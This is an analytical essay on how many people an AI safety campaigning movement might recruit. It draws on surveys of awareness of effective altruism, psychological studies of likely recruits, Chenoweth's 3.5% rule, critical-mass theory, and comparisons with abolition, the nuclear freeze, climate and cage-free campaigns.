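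Volunteers are the hardest to find among effective altruists. The typical member is in their early thirties and works full-time, and the most committed often feel that they already do their share at work. A small number of them could still help an AI safety movement a lot by founding and training local groups. But most of the people who attend meetings, and almost all of the conservatives, would have to come from outside effective altruism.

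### A question that would replace the guesses

The next EA Survey could settle much of this by asking, "In the past 12 months, on how many days did you do unpaid campaigning on AI, such as attending a demonstration, telephoning voters or visiting a representative?" Past action is a better guide than stated willingness, because people overstate what they intend to do. The survey could then ask those who answered "none" whether their job prevented it, they disagreed with the available campaigns, or nobody had asked them. Organisers could do most about the last of these reasons.

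The survey should also make respondents choose a single top cause, and ask whether they give a tenth of their income or chose their career on effective altruist grounds. With 2,000 respondents, about 700 would probably put AI first, enough to measure a share of around 20% among them to within three percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance variation in who responds, and the survey might still attract a larger or smaller share of campaigners than the community has.

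80,000 Hours could put the same question about campaigning to a wider group, including people who have dropped the effective altruist label or never used it. It now runs the sign-up form behind *Fill out this census*, which invites everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI. But the form asks for names and passes answers to organisations that are hiring, so the campaigning question would need to be anonymous. Otherwise, an AI company's employee might hesitate to say they had joined a protest.

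## How many more people might take up the commitments

If another 5% of American adults learned what effective altruism is over the next decade, perhaps 10,000 of them would become committed effective altruists. The number of recruits depends on how many people hear of the idea, how many of them are inclined to like it, and how many of those act on it. Researchers have measured the first fairly well, the second roughly, and the third hardly at all.

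### How many Americans have heard of it

Very few Americans know what effective altruism is. Rethink Priorities estimated from its Pulse survey of about 5,600 US adults, run between February and April 2025, that 12% would claim to have heard of it. But 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers invented. The researchers therefore asked people who thought they understood effective altruism to explain it. Only 1–2% of adults could give an explanation that at least alluded to its core ideas, and fewer than 1% could state one of those ideas clearly or name someone connected with the movement. With about 270 million adults in the United States, 1–2% is roughly 2.7 to 5.4 million people.

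Awareness of effective altruism was highest among graduates, people on high incomes and those aged 25 to 45, and men were two to three times as likely as women to know of it. Of the adults surveyed, 63% said they had heard of Doctors Without Borders, but only 6% had heard of GiveWell and about 1% of 80,000 Hours. More people had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried (20%) than of effective altruism.

There seems to be no published measurement of how many people have heard of effective altruism since the autumn of 2026, when Coxon's resignation and the Trump administration's attacks put it in the news. The FTX scandal suggests that this publicity may not have changed awareness much. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports an April 2022 survey in which 19% of adults claimed to know the term. In an October survey after FTX collapsed, the figure was about 16%, according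 to a forum post that The Nonlinear Library republished. This year's attacks named the movement more directly, so they could have had a larger effect, though not necessarily one that helps recruitment.

### First reactions

Pulse showed a short description of effective altruism to respondents who didn't know of it, and 57% reacted positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans (67% against 50%). Reactions were slightly less positive than in 2024, especially among Republicans, older people and those with less education. People who already knew of effective altruism were more divided, with 65–70% viewing it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had heard of FTX gave it lower ratings.

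The description mentioned comparing charities and supporting the best ones, but it didn't ask readers to give anything up. An earlier wave of Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, which surveyed 4,890 adults in 2024, asked half of them whether it was possible and morally good for most Americans to give 10% of their incomes to charities helping people in poor countries. More people disagreed than agreed at every income level, and overall more than three times as many disagreed strongly as agreed strongly. But the question was blunter than a real invitation to pledge, and someone could reject a rule for most Americans yet choose to give a tenth themselves.

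Some of the resistance may come from people underestimating how rich they are by world standards. People with household incomes of $50,000–79,999 before tax guessed, on average, that they were richer than 43% of the world's households. Giving What We Can's calculator puts the figure at about 83% for a family of four with $50,000 after tax. But Rethink Priorities expected that many people would remain reluctant even after learning this, because they judge their wealth by local standards and have bills to pay.

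The survey also found that 54% of adults had given to charity in the past year. About 2% of donors had used a recognised charity evaluator, nearly always Charity Navigator, and two respondents mentioned GiveWell. Rethink Priorities thought many more people could become interested in effective giving, but did not think many millions of Americans were ready to become highly engaged in the movement.

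### What makes someone a likely recruit

Proto-EAs are people who find effective altruism appealing when they first encounter it. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) describes surveys that Schubert, Caviola and two colleagues ran to find out what distinguishes these people. The team wrote more than 100 statements about helping others and asked Americans online how much they agreed with each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together.

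Two traits emerged, and the researchers built a scale of six statements for each:

- **Expansive altruism** is a willingness to give up money or time for others, including distant strangers, future generations and animals. One statement is about changing careers to improve the lives of people in need, and another is about making significant sacrifices for people one will never meet.
- **Effectiveness-focus** is a willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even when the choice is uncomfortable. One statement is about declining to help one person so as to help a larger number, and another is about following the evidence when one's emotions favour a different option.

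The two traits are only weakly correlated (r = .23), so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Many people are generous but dislike ranking good causes, or are happy to rank them but don't want to give much away. The researchers think someone probably needs to score high on both scales to find effective altruism immediately appealing.

| Sample | People | At least 5 on both scales | At least 6 on both scales |
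|---|---|---|---|
| US adults recruited online | 534 | 14% | 3% |
| New York University students, recruited through the business school | 96 | 6% | 2% |
| New York University students, a broader sample | 938 | 12% | 2% |
| Self-identified effective altruists | 226 | 81% | 33% |

These percentages may not hold for the whole country. The 3% in the first row is 15 people. The 6% in the second is six students, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 13%. The adults were paid survey-takers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who may differ from other Americans in ways that affect their answers. Schubert and Caviola had heard effective altruism community builders estimate the potential share of the population at anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. The surveys suggest that more than 0.1% of people would like the ideas, but fewer than 0.1% might act on them.

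The scales probably also exaggerate enthusiasm. Agreeing with any statement raises a person's score, and some people agree with nearly everything in a survey. If both scores were normally distributed with the averages and spread the researchers found, and correlated at .23, about 11% of people would score 5 or above on both scales and a little over 1% would score 6 or above. The actual figures were 14% and 3%. Habitual agreement could explain the excess at the top, but so few people scored that high that it could also be chance or a real cluster of enthusiasts.

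Neither cut-off separates likely recruits from everyone else. A cut-off of 6 on both scales excludes two thirds of the people who already call themselves effective altruists. A cut-off of 5 includes most of them, but it also includes 14% of the adult population, or about 38 million people. Effective altruists may also have come to agree with the statements only after joining.

The scales do help predict who might make a sacrifice. Effectiveness-focus predicted agreement with a short introduction to effective altruism better than expansive altruism did (r = .49 against .32). But expansive altruism predicted whether people would consider giving away 10% of their income (r = .42), while effectiveness-focus hardly did. Recruiters who look for people who enjoy arguing about cost-effectiveness may therefore find many who agree with effective altruism but few who would give that much.

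### The psychology of people who already give

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public with similar demographics. The effective altruists said they gave 15.6% of their income on average, the organ donors 10.5% and the public 3.7%. The effective altruists also reported more than two and a half times as much volunteering as the public. They are evidently willing to give unpaid time, though not necessarily to campaigning.

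Effective altruists did better than the public on reasoning tests, including puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and they enjoyed hard thinking more. Their empathy was about average on most measures, though they were worse at identifying emotions in written statements. The organ donors were unusually empathetic and did worse than the public on the puzzles. When asked directly, they rated effectiveness as less important than the public did, but they chose effective charities more often when they had to allocate money. A campaign that relied on compassion might recruit people like the donors, who would make great sacrifices but might never be drawn to effective altruism.

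People who were more empathetic or better at reasoning tended to help strangers more effectively. Among the public, better reasoners put more weight on effectiveness only if they were also empathetic, which is another reason to expect few natural recruits. But among effective altruists, better reasoners gave and volunteered less. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make people think more about what else they could do with their money. The study can't establish causation, and its effective altruists came from places like the EA Forum and Giving What We Can's Slack channel, where the most involved people are easiest to find.

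*Who gives?* (Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom, 2023) compared 294 people who had taken the 10% Pledge with 240 other people from the same six countries. The pledgers cared about a wider range of beings, enjoyed complex thinking more, were more willing to revise their beliefs and were better at recognising fear in photographs of faces. The last two results fit poorly with those of Law and colleagues, who found that effective altruists had trouble with written emotions and did not differ from others in willingness to revise beliefs. Some of the differences in the pledge study may reflect money or schooling, because the comparison group matched the pledgers only by country and the researchers didn't measure income, as PsyPost's *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* points out. Both studies found wide moral concern and a taste for hard thinking, but many people with both qualities never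 pledge anything.

### From willingness to action

In the online surveys of American adults, 45% said they would consider giving 10% of their income and 48% said they were open to changing careers. At the low end of the Pulse estimate, 2.7 million Americans know what effective altruism is. If 45% of them would consider giving a tenth of their income, that is about 1.2 million people. Only about 11,500 people worldwide have pledged, so even if all of them were American, fewer than one in 100 of those willing to consider it would have pledged. The comparison is a little unfair, since someone can know of effective altruism without having heard of the pledge.

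The larger New York University survey, from April 2022, also tested whether students acted on their stated interest. In it, 63% said they could imagine giving a tenth of their income, and 27% said they would like the effective altruism newsletter. When the interested students were shown a link to the newsletter, 2.3% of the whole sample clicked it. The Centre for Effective Altruism recorded only two new subscribers with the university's email addresses during the survey. 80,000 Hours gained more, with 17 new subscribers to its own newsletter, though subscribing is free.

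Some people who agree with effective altruism lack the determination to act on it or the willingness to work with others. Schubert and Caviola consider both traits important but haven't yet tested whether either predicts involvement. Even committed members don't always act on their principles. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* found that effective altruists who believed more strongly in impartial helping had more impartial attitudes but didn't give more to effective causes in a task with real money.

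Moral arguments can get people to give small amounts. Schubert and Caviola describe a contest in which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman invited short arguments for giving to charity and tested the five best on thousands of people. Participants could donate up to $10 or keep it. Those who read no argument gave $2.58 on average, and those who read one of the five gave between $3.32 and $3.98, or 29–54% more. That is an impressive increase for a few paragraphs, but the participants had only just been offered the money, and giving away a tenth of one's salary every year is a much larger request.

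### An estimate for the United States

The table estimates how many Americans might become committed effective altruists over the next ten years, beyond those who already are.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 270 million | 270 million | 270 million | Approximate population |
| Strongly disposed to effective altruism | 1% | 3% | 14% | Scores on the two scales, with a lower value to allow for habitual agreement |
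| Newly learn what it is | 1% | 5% | 20% | Guess; 1–2% know so far |
| Take up a commitment | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | Newsletter sign-ups among students; a guess; the share of trial pledgers who took the full pledge |
| **New committed effective altruists** | **50** | **8,000** | **760,000** | |

The last step, the share who act, adds the most uncertainty. With the other steps at their middle values, raising this share from low to high raises the total from about 800 to 40,000. The same change in the share who learn of effective altruism raises it from 1,600 to 32,000, and in the share disposed to it, from 2,700 to 38,000. The two figures for action are also very rough guides, because joining a mailing list is much easier than giving away a tenth of one's income, and people who try a temporary pledge are already unusually keen.

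The size of the present community rules out both extremes in the table. Assuming that 40% of the world's roughly 8,000 committed effective altruists are American, there are about 3,200 in the US. Roughly 4 million Americans know what effective altruism is, so about one in 1,300 of them has taken up a commitment. The table's high values would imply 57,000 committed Americans among those 4 million, and its low values about 80. The extremes fail because a looser definition of "disposed" takes in more people, but a smaller share of them will act.

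Using the rate of one in 1,300 avoids having to define who is disposed to take up a commitment. At that rate, if another 1% of adults learned what effective altruism is, about 2,000 of them would take up a commitment. The number would be about 10,000 if another 5% learned what it is, and about 40,000 if another 20% did. The main uncertainty in this method is how many people effective altruists can reach. Even if every adult in the country learned what effective altruism is, only about 200,000 would take up a commitment at the same rate.

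The rate could easily change. Many people who already know of effective altruism went looking for something like it or have friends who are involved, so people who hear of it later may be less likely to commit. But New York University students who already knew of it scored no higher on the two scales than those who didn't, which suggests that people who haven't yet heard of it are not much less suited to it.

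Most of these recruits wouldn't campaign on AI. The earlier middle estimate was that about one committed effective altruist in 18 would do so regularly, so 10,000 recruits would supply about 560 regular campaigners and 200,000 about 11,000. The New York University students were less interested in a career reducing risks from AI than in any of the other six options they saw, though that was before the release of ChatGPT.

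### Temperament or lack of contact

Temperament may be one reason so few people have committed to effective altruism. It appeals most to people with two traits that rarely occur together, and acting on it also takes determination. Millions of Americans already know roughly what it is, but only a few thousand have taken up its commitments. If temperament is the limit, more advertising would mostly reach people who approve of the ideas but don't act on them.

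The other explanation is that most suitable people have never been properly introduced to effective altruism. In the larger New York University survey, 83 of the 938 students scored at least 5 on both scales, agreed with a summary of effective altruism and wanted to learn more. Only 12 of the 83 clearly knew what it was beforehand. The researchers estimated that about 3,800 students at the university were very sympathetic to effective altruism but didn't know of it. They also estimated, from the local group's figures, that only about 175 current students had ever taken part in it.

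Agreement among the students barely varied with gender, test scores or most subjects of study. Lucassen, a community organiser who commented on the results, concluded that the stereotypical effective altruist reflects who founded the movement more than who likes its ideas. Pulse partly supports this. Women and Black and Hispanic adults liked the description of effective altruism more than the average American, but were less likely to have heard of it. Rethink Priorities cautioned that these groups might like other altruistic movements even more.

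Temperament probably prevents effective altruism from ever becoming a mass movement, and lack of contact probably keeps it much smaller than it could be. Three per cent of American adults is a small share of the country, but it is about 8 million people, far more than the present community, and hardly any of them know what effective altruism is. The evidence for temperament is also weaker than it looks. Many of the 4 million who know of effective altruism may only have read an article about it, which is a poor test of whether someone could become committed, because friends and groups play a large part in getting members deeply involved.

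### An experiment to tell them apart

A trial could test this by giving randomly chosen people the sort of contact that committed members often had. Researchers would first give the two scales to 20,000 American adults without mentioning effective altruism. If the earlier online survey is a good guide, about 2,800 of those who had never heard of effective altruism would score at least 5 on both. The researchers would invite a random half of these to an eight-week discussion course with people like themselves who had taken the pledge, followed by monthly meetings. The other half would get a course of the same length on an unrelated subject. The researchers would do the same with another 2,800 people who had lower scores.

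After two years, the researchers would check donation receipts and jobs, and ask how many days each person had spent on unpaid campaigning. They would have to count everyone they invited, including those who dropped out, or the course would look better than it was. A short text wouldn't be an adequate substitute. In *Pilot study results*, a psychology student told people about large differences in cost-effectiveness between charities and found that this didn't make them more interested in effective altruism.

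At the rate implied by the present community, about 8 of the 1,400 high scorers invited to the course would take up a commitment. If only about that many did so after months of personal contact, this would suggest that temperament is the main limit on how many people commit. If 40 or more did so and hardly anyone in the comparison group did, lack of contact would better explain why so few people commit now, and effective altruists would have good reason to spend much more on local groups. If the lower scorers committed about as often as the high scorers, the scales would be poor predictors of who commits, and recruiters would do better to invite people more widely.

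## How many people other movements needed

The best-known estimate of how many people a campaign needs is 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States. It is based on attempts to overthrow governments, whereas a campaign about AI would try to change policy. One American protest movement shifted votes in elections and in Congress with less than a tenth of that share. British abolitionists collected signatures from more than 3.5% of the population, but the law they wanted still took another 15 years to pass.

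### The 3.5% rule

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist now at Harvard, initially doubted that unarmed movements did better than armed ones. At a workshop in 2006, the readings mostly covered successes, such as Poland's Solidarity movement, and Chenoweth kept thinking of failures, such as Tiananmen Square. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) recounts that Maria Stephan, another participant, challenged Chenoweth to design a proper test. Together they compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006.

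The study included a campaign only if it had at least 1,000 participants and sought to bring down a government, end an occupation or win a territory's independence. To count as a success, a campaign had to achieve its aim within a year of its peak. India's independence movement counted as only a partial success because the British took longer than that to leave. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones.

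The 3.5% figure came later, when Chenoweth was preparing a workshop for activists (Matthews, 2020, *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*). Every campaign in the data that had mobilised at least 3.5% of the population had won. The count includes only people observed at the campaign's largest single event, usually a demonstration. Ten marches of 100,000 people therefore count as 100,000, not a million, according to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists. A crowd of 3.5% of the population disrupts the economy and suggests that many more people agree with it. It may also persuade officials and soldiers to change sides.

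Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule a tendency rather than a law. The uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population joined it. The other known exception is Brunei in 1962. Both were small monarchies with powerful foreign backers, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth thinks organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as size, and often develop before a movement grows large.

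Nobody knows whether the rule holds for a movement that deliberately aims at 3.5%. The campaigns in the data reached it as a by-product of years of organising, before the rule was known. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful, winning about 65% of the time in the 1990s and less than 34% since 2010. Chenoweth's explanations include governments that have learned to keep their soldiers loyal, and campaigns that rely on street protests alone, which are now easy to organise online.

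Some supporters of the rule have misread the original data, which cover 323 campaigns in total, including armed ones and failures. For example, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes more than 300 cases in which 3.5% of the population or less brought about transformative change.

### Changing a policy instead of a government

The original data contain no campaign to change a law in a liberal democracy. Matthews found no nonviolent campaigns from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. Even the American civil rights movement is missing. According to an article published by PBS (2023), the reason is that it is harder to say whether a movement for civil rights, women's suffrage or animal welfare has won. Asked about campaigns for goals like these in a 2016 radio interview, Chenoweth answered, "we don't know yet".

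Matthews was writing about Extinction Rebellion, a climate group he had joined. The group claimed on its American website that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" once 3.5% of the population keeps up resistance. He thought this belief had led the group to concentrate on disrupting capital cities and neglect other tactics, such as lobbying or blocking fossil fuel projects.

The rule's threshold could be too low or too high for AI policy. A dictator may fall when the police refuse to fire on a crowd, but nothing similar would force a legislature to regulate AI. Elected governments can absorb a movement by granting a few of its demands, appointing its leaders to committees or referring the question to a commission. But elected politicians can lose their seats over a few thousand votes, so they may give way to a much smaller movement than a dictator would.

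If the rule did apply, effective altruists would be far too few, because 3.5% of Americans is about 12 million people, or 1,500 times the 8,000 or so committed effective altruists in the world. Chenoweth pointed out in 2019 that 3.5% of Americans was about three times the turnout at the 2017 Women's March, and imagined a group that size refusing to cooperate with the government for 9 to 18 months (quoted in Peace News' *XR*). The "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025 drew nearly 7 million people, or about 2% of the population.

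Some of the best evidence on protest in a democracy comes from *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013), which studies the conservative Tea Party movement's rallies on April 15, 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people, or 0.14–0.26% of the population, attended more than 500 rallies that day. Large rallies tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters, so simply comparing large and small ones would prove little. The study therefore compares places where it rained that day with places that were equally likely to get rain but stayed dry.

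More people attended Tea Party rallies in areas where it was dry. Those areas later had stronger local Tea Party groups and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 elections, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. An extra 0.1% of the population protesting, or 700 people in a congressional district of 700,000, raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.9 percentage points. The effect on Congress didn't fade with time. Madestam and colleagues think that people met at the rallies, formed local groups and then persuaded their neighbours.

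The Tea Party had advantages that an AI movement may lack. It pushed one party further in a direction that party was already going. Its success was a general move to the right, and it did not stop the health care law that Congress passed in March 2010. Still, the study suggests that a protest movement in a democracy can have political effects with far less than 3.5% of the population. The share of Americans who joined the Tea Party protests would be roughly 500,000 to 900,000 people today, at least 60 times the number of committed effective altruists.

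Larger protests aren't always more successful. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues (2023) argue that size matters under any political system, partly because a large crowd's views are likely to be closer to the average person's. But *Friday on my mind*, a study of mostly Muslim countries, found that larger protests were less likely to win concessions. It used Friday, the weekly day of communal prayer, to isolate changes in protest size that were unrelated to the grievance. One possible explanation is that governments respond to protests that surprise them, and everyone expects a crowd on a Friday. An AI march that organisers announce months ahead might be less effective for the same reason.

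### How a few people can start a large movement

The first people to join a campaign often get the least reward, because they make sacrifices and see no result. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell developed the theory of critical mass to explain why anyone joins early. They were responding to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued in 1965 that people who share a benefit tend to leave the work of winning it to others.

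Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, added two facts about real groups. People differ greatly in how much they care and how much they can give, and they pay attention to what others have already done. A person's expected net gain from contributing is

N(r) = V × P(r) − k × r

where r is the amount contributed, V is how much the person values success, P(r) is the chance of success and k is the cost of each unit. Someone who joins late compares the cost of their own contribution with the further rise in P that it would bring.

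The shape of P therefore matters a lot. Oliver and colleagues give the example of telephoning city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call does the most good and later ones add less and less, which they call a decelerating case. In a poor area with little political influence, officials ignore the first calls and start to worry only when there are dozens, which is an accelerating case. The chances of repair in the table are from their example. The last column shows how much a repaired road must be worth to someone before calling is worthwhile, if each call is $1 worth of trouble.

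| Area | Calls | Chance of repair afterwards | Value that makes a call worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class | 1st | 40% | $2.50 |
| Middle-class | 2nd | 70% | $3.33 |
| Middle-class | 3rd | 80% | $10 |
| Middle-class | 6th | 90% | $50 |
| Poor | 1st to 20th | 1% | $2,000 each |
| Poor | 21st to 40th | 10% | $222 each |
| Poor | 41st to 60th | 90% | $25 each |

If the repair is worth $30 to every resident, three to five people call in the middle-class area and the city probably fixes the road. In the poor area nobody calls, although 60 calls would cost only $60 and would very likely get the road fixed. But if a critical mass of 40 unusually determined people make the first calls, everyone else gains by joining in, and more and more people call. Oliver and colleagues thought most opportunities for collective action have high starting costs like these, which is why usually nothing happens.

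People can get past the flat part of the curve in other ways. One rich person can pay for it alone, or someone may contribute because they expect their example to bring in others. Oliver and colleagues imagine a homeowner, Jones, who will lose $30,000 if the local school closes and could put $10,000 into a legal fund. That $10,000 alone raises the chance of saving the school by 1.56 percentage points, which is worth only $468 to Jones. If it leads the neighbours to add the $90,000 needed for certain victory, Jones comes out $20,000 ahead. An agreement to return everyone's money unless all of them pay has the same effect.

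The inside strategy in AI safety probably resembles the middle-class area, because the first good expert to brief a senator teaches them a lot and the twentieth adds little. Letters from voters are more likely to resemble the poor area, because an office can ignore a handful of them. The civil rights movement used both routes. A few lawyers and plaintiffs won the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, while the Montgomery bus boycott needed most of the city's black residents.

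Effective altruists are well suited to bearing the starting costs, because their concern for strangers makes V very large. This partly answers Centola's (2013) question about where the theory's critical mass comes from. A large population also helps. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, showed that when a benefit costs about the same however many people share it, as a law on AI does, a larger group is more likely to contain enough unusually motivated people.

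But the critical mass succeeds only if other people follow. The theory also assumes that people know how results grow with effort and how much others have already done. Nobody knows how many letters or marches it would take before AI policy started to move quickly, or whether there is any such point. If there isn't, a core group that keeps working will exhaust itself without achieving much.

### Four movements compared

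Four movements show how differently a core and its wider support can fit together.

| Movement | Core | Wider support | Link between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British campaign against the slave trade | 12 founders, 9 of them Quakers | About 390,000 petition signatures in 1792; perhaps 300,000 people in a sugar boycott | A travelling organiser, local committees and friendly MPs | A ban on the trade in 1807, after 20 years |
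| US nuclear freeze | A few hundred organisers | About 1 million people at one rally; majorities in most referendums | Churches, town meetings and a very simple demand | A symbolic vote in the House but no freeze; possibly some influence on a 1987 treaty |
| Climate movement since 2018 | A few founders and student strikers | More than 7 million strikers worldwide in September 2019, by the organisers' count | Schools, local groups and social media | Many declarations of emergency; an uncertain effect on emissions |
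| Farmed-animal campaigns aimed at companies | Mostly paid staff; no good count | Few active supporters, but wide dislike of cages | The threat of bad publicity | More than 2,500 company commitments on eggs |

### British abolition

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that abolition gives him hope, because campaigners ended slavery even though it was deeply embedded in the British economy. Abolition is also a good test of what a small moral minority can do. Historians estimate that England had around 20,000 Quakers in the late eighteenth century, or roughly one person in 400. They had demanding rules about how to live. In 1783 they petitioned Parliament against the slave trade on their own, and the petition failed.

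The committee founded in 1787, mostly by Quakers, did better because it reached beyond Quakers. They supplied money, a printer and correspondents in towns across the country, but they could not sit in Parliament, and many people thought them odd. The committee's Anglican allies included Thomas Clarkson, who rode around Britain gathering evidence and helping to start local committees, and the MP William Wilberforce. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, toured the country with his autobiography.

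Support for abolishing the British slave trade grew very fast. Parliament received about 100 petitions in 1788, and the one from Manchester alone had more than 10,000 signatures. Historians such as Seymour Drescher and J. R. Oldfield count 519 petitions in 1792, with some 390,000 signatures. That was about 4% of the population. The sugar boycott is harder to measure. The usual figure of 300,000 participants is an estimate by Thomas Clarkson, who campaigned for abolition and had an incentive to overstate it. The boycott allowed women, who seldom signed the petitions, to take part at home.

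This was not enough to win quickly. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled, and the war with revolutionary France soon made popular campaigning look dangerous. The breakthrough came in 1806, when the abolitionists' allies got Parliament to ban a large part of the trade, partly by presenting the ban as a measure against France. Parliament banned the rest in 1807. The mass campaign had made abolition a national issue, and a few insiders later got it passed when there was much less public agitation.

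The British campaign against the slave trade is an encouraging case for AI safety because a small group with unusual ethics started a movement that hundreds of thousands joined, mostly to help people they would never meet. But its demand was simpler. Anyone could understand a ban on slave ships, and officials could check whether one had sailed, while nobody has yet worked out which rules would make advanced AI safe. Abolitionists did face a similar international problem, since defenders of the trade warned that France would take whatever business Britain gave up. Slavery itself lasted another three decades after the 1807 law, which is too long to wait for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

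### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest match for a proposed pause in AI. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists in western Massachusetts put the idea on local ballots that year, and about 300 people attended the first national conference in 1981. Because the demand fitted into a sentence, a church or a town meeting could endorse it without joining an organization.

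According to the historian Lawrence Wittner, about a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, equal to 0.4% of Americans. In November, nuclear freeze proposals passed in most of the states that voted on them. The House of Representatives approved a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but voted the same month to fund the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984.

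Politicians had found a way to agree with the movement while giving up almost nothing. Leicht fears that politicians would respond to a vague demand about AI in the same way. Wittner still credits the wider peace movement with pushing Reagan towards the talks that led to a 1987 treaty abolishing a class of missiles. Other historians give more credit to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.

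A nuclear freeze and an AI pause both require rival powers to stop together and check on each other. But Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was much easier to imagine in 1983 than loss of control of AI is now. Most people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack, could build on those memories. People have no comparable memories of losing control of AI. Ordinary people also had no use for nuclear weapons, whereas many would miss out on a better chatbot or a new medicine under an AI pause.

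### The climate movement

The recent climate protests started small. Greta Thunberg began protesting outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, and just over a year later one week of climate strikes drew several million people. Extinction Rebellion, which started in late 2018, soon had more than 485 local groups in over 60 countries.

New Zealand came close to testing the 3.5% rule. About 170,000 people there, 3.5% of the population, joined the climate strike of September 27, 2019, and Greenpeace told supporters that this was "enough to change our world". Six weeks later, Parliament almost unanimously passed a law on reaching net zero carbon emissions. But the government had introduced the bill in May, so the strike at most helped it pass.

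Elsewhere, the movement had a clearer effect on what governments said than on what they did. By June 2020, 1,732 jurisdictions with a combined population of 820 million had declared a climate emergency, according to Matthews, but a declaration by itself doesn't cut emissions. Insulate Britain, a small, disliked group that blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, may have had more effect on one narrow policy, though it later said it had failed. Social Change Lab, which has also studied AI activism, told Transformer that the protests greatly raised the profile of home insulation and that moderate groups then won real changes.

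Climate and AI campaigners both rely on expert warnings about harm that lies mostly in the future, and both face a rich industry. Every tonne of carbon left in the ground helps a little, but if the main danger from AI is the first system that escapes control, slowing nine companies out of ten might achieve very little. However, only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, while billions of people cause emissions, so governments would have far fewer people to regulate.

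### Farmed-animal campaigns

Campaigns against cages for hens have needed the fewest people. Campaigners usually start by privately asking a restaurant chain or supermarket to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it refuses, they organise protests, advertisements and complaints to its directors until it agrees. Each company that agrees makes it harder for the next to refuse, as in the accelerating case. Most customers have never campaigned for hens, but enough of them dislike cages for the publicity to damage the company.

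About 6% of American hens were cage-free in 2015 and about 40% by 2024, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Voters deserve some of the credit, because several states, including California after a 2018 referendum, also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. There seems to be no careful published count of how many people ran the company campaigns. This gap matters because effective altruists have contributed more to this movement than to the other three.

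AI companies are also few and care about their reputations. But cage-free eggs cost a restaurant chain only a little more, while stopping work on more capable models would threaten an AI company's whole business. Animal campaigners mostly targeted the companies that buy eggs, not the farmers. The equivalent for AI would be to press banks, hospitals and other large customers to buy only from companies that accept outside audits. A few hundred people might well be enough for that, though it would do nothing about models that a company uses only internally.

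### Why numbers alone explain little

In all four movements, a small core did the early work. Where large numbers of people joined, they did something fairly easy, such as signing a petition, giving up sugar or missing a day of school. People could oppose the slave trade without becoming Quakers. This counts against the idea that an AI safety movement can grow only as fast as effective altruism does.

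The number of supporters doesn't predict whether a movement wins, though. The freeze campaign had majority support and held one of the largest rallies in American history, but it didn't win a freeze. The animal campaigns won thousands of commitments with few active supporters. How much their opponents stood to lose seems to explain more. A food company could agree to change the eggs it used without much harm, while a freeze would have overturned Reagan's defence policy. On that view, an AI campaign could win compulsory audits with far fewer people than it would need to win a pause, because audits would harm the companies much less.

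Four cases can't establish this, and they are a biased sample because people remember the movements that won or at least drew large crowds. Thousands of others held a few meetings and disappeared, and some of them probably had a determined core and a good plan too. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable change in policy since 1945, but that figure means little unless we know how many groups tried. Chenoweth's data include failed campaigns, but only those that had already attracted 1,000 people.

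Activists can also copy tactics that don't work. Matthews describes a study of American students in the 1980s who built imitation shantytowns on campus to pressure their universities to sell investments linked to South Africa. The tactic spread quickly because it attracted journalists and looked impressive, but universities that had shantytowns sold these investments more slowly than those without them.

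### Evidence that would settle the numbers

Researchers could build a better version of Chenoweth's data for policy campaigns. They would start with every organised attempt to pass or block a certain kind of law in several democracies, including attempts that soon collapsed. For each one, they would record how many people took part regularly, how many came to the largest event, how much the opponents spent, what the law would have cost those opponents, and what happened within five years. Sociologists have usually counted protest events rather than people, a practice that Biggs (2015) criticises in *Size Matters*. Counting events treats ten pickets of five people the same as ten marches of 50,000.

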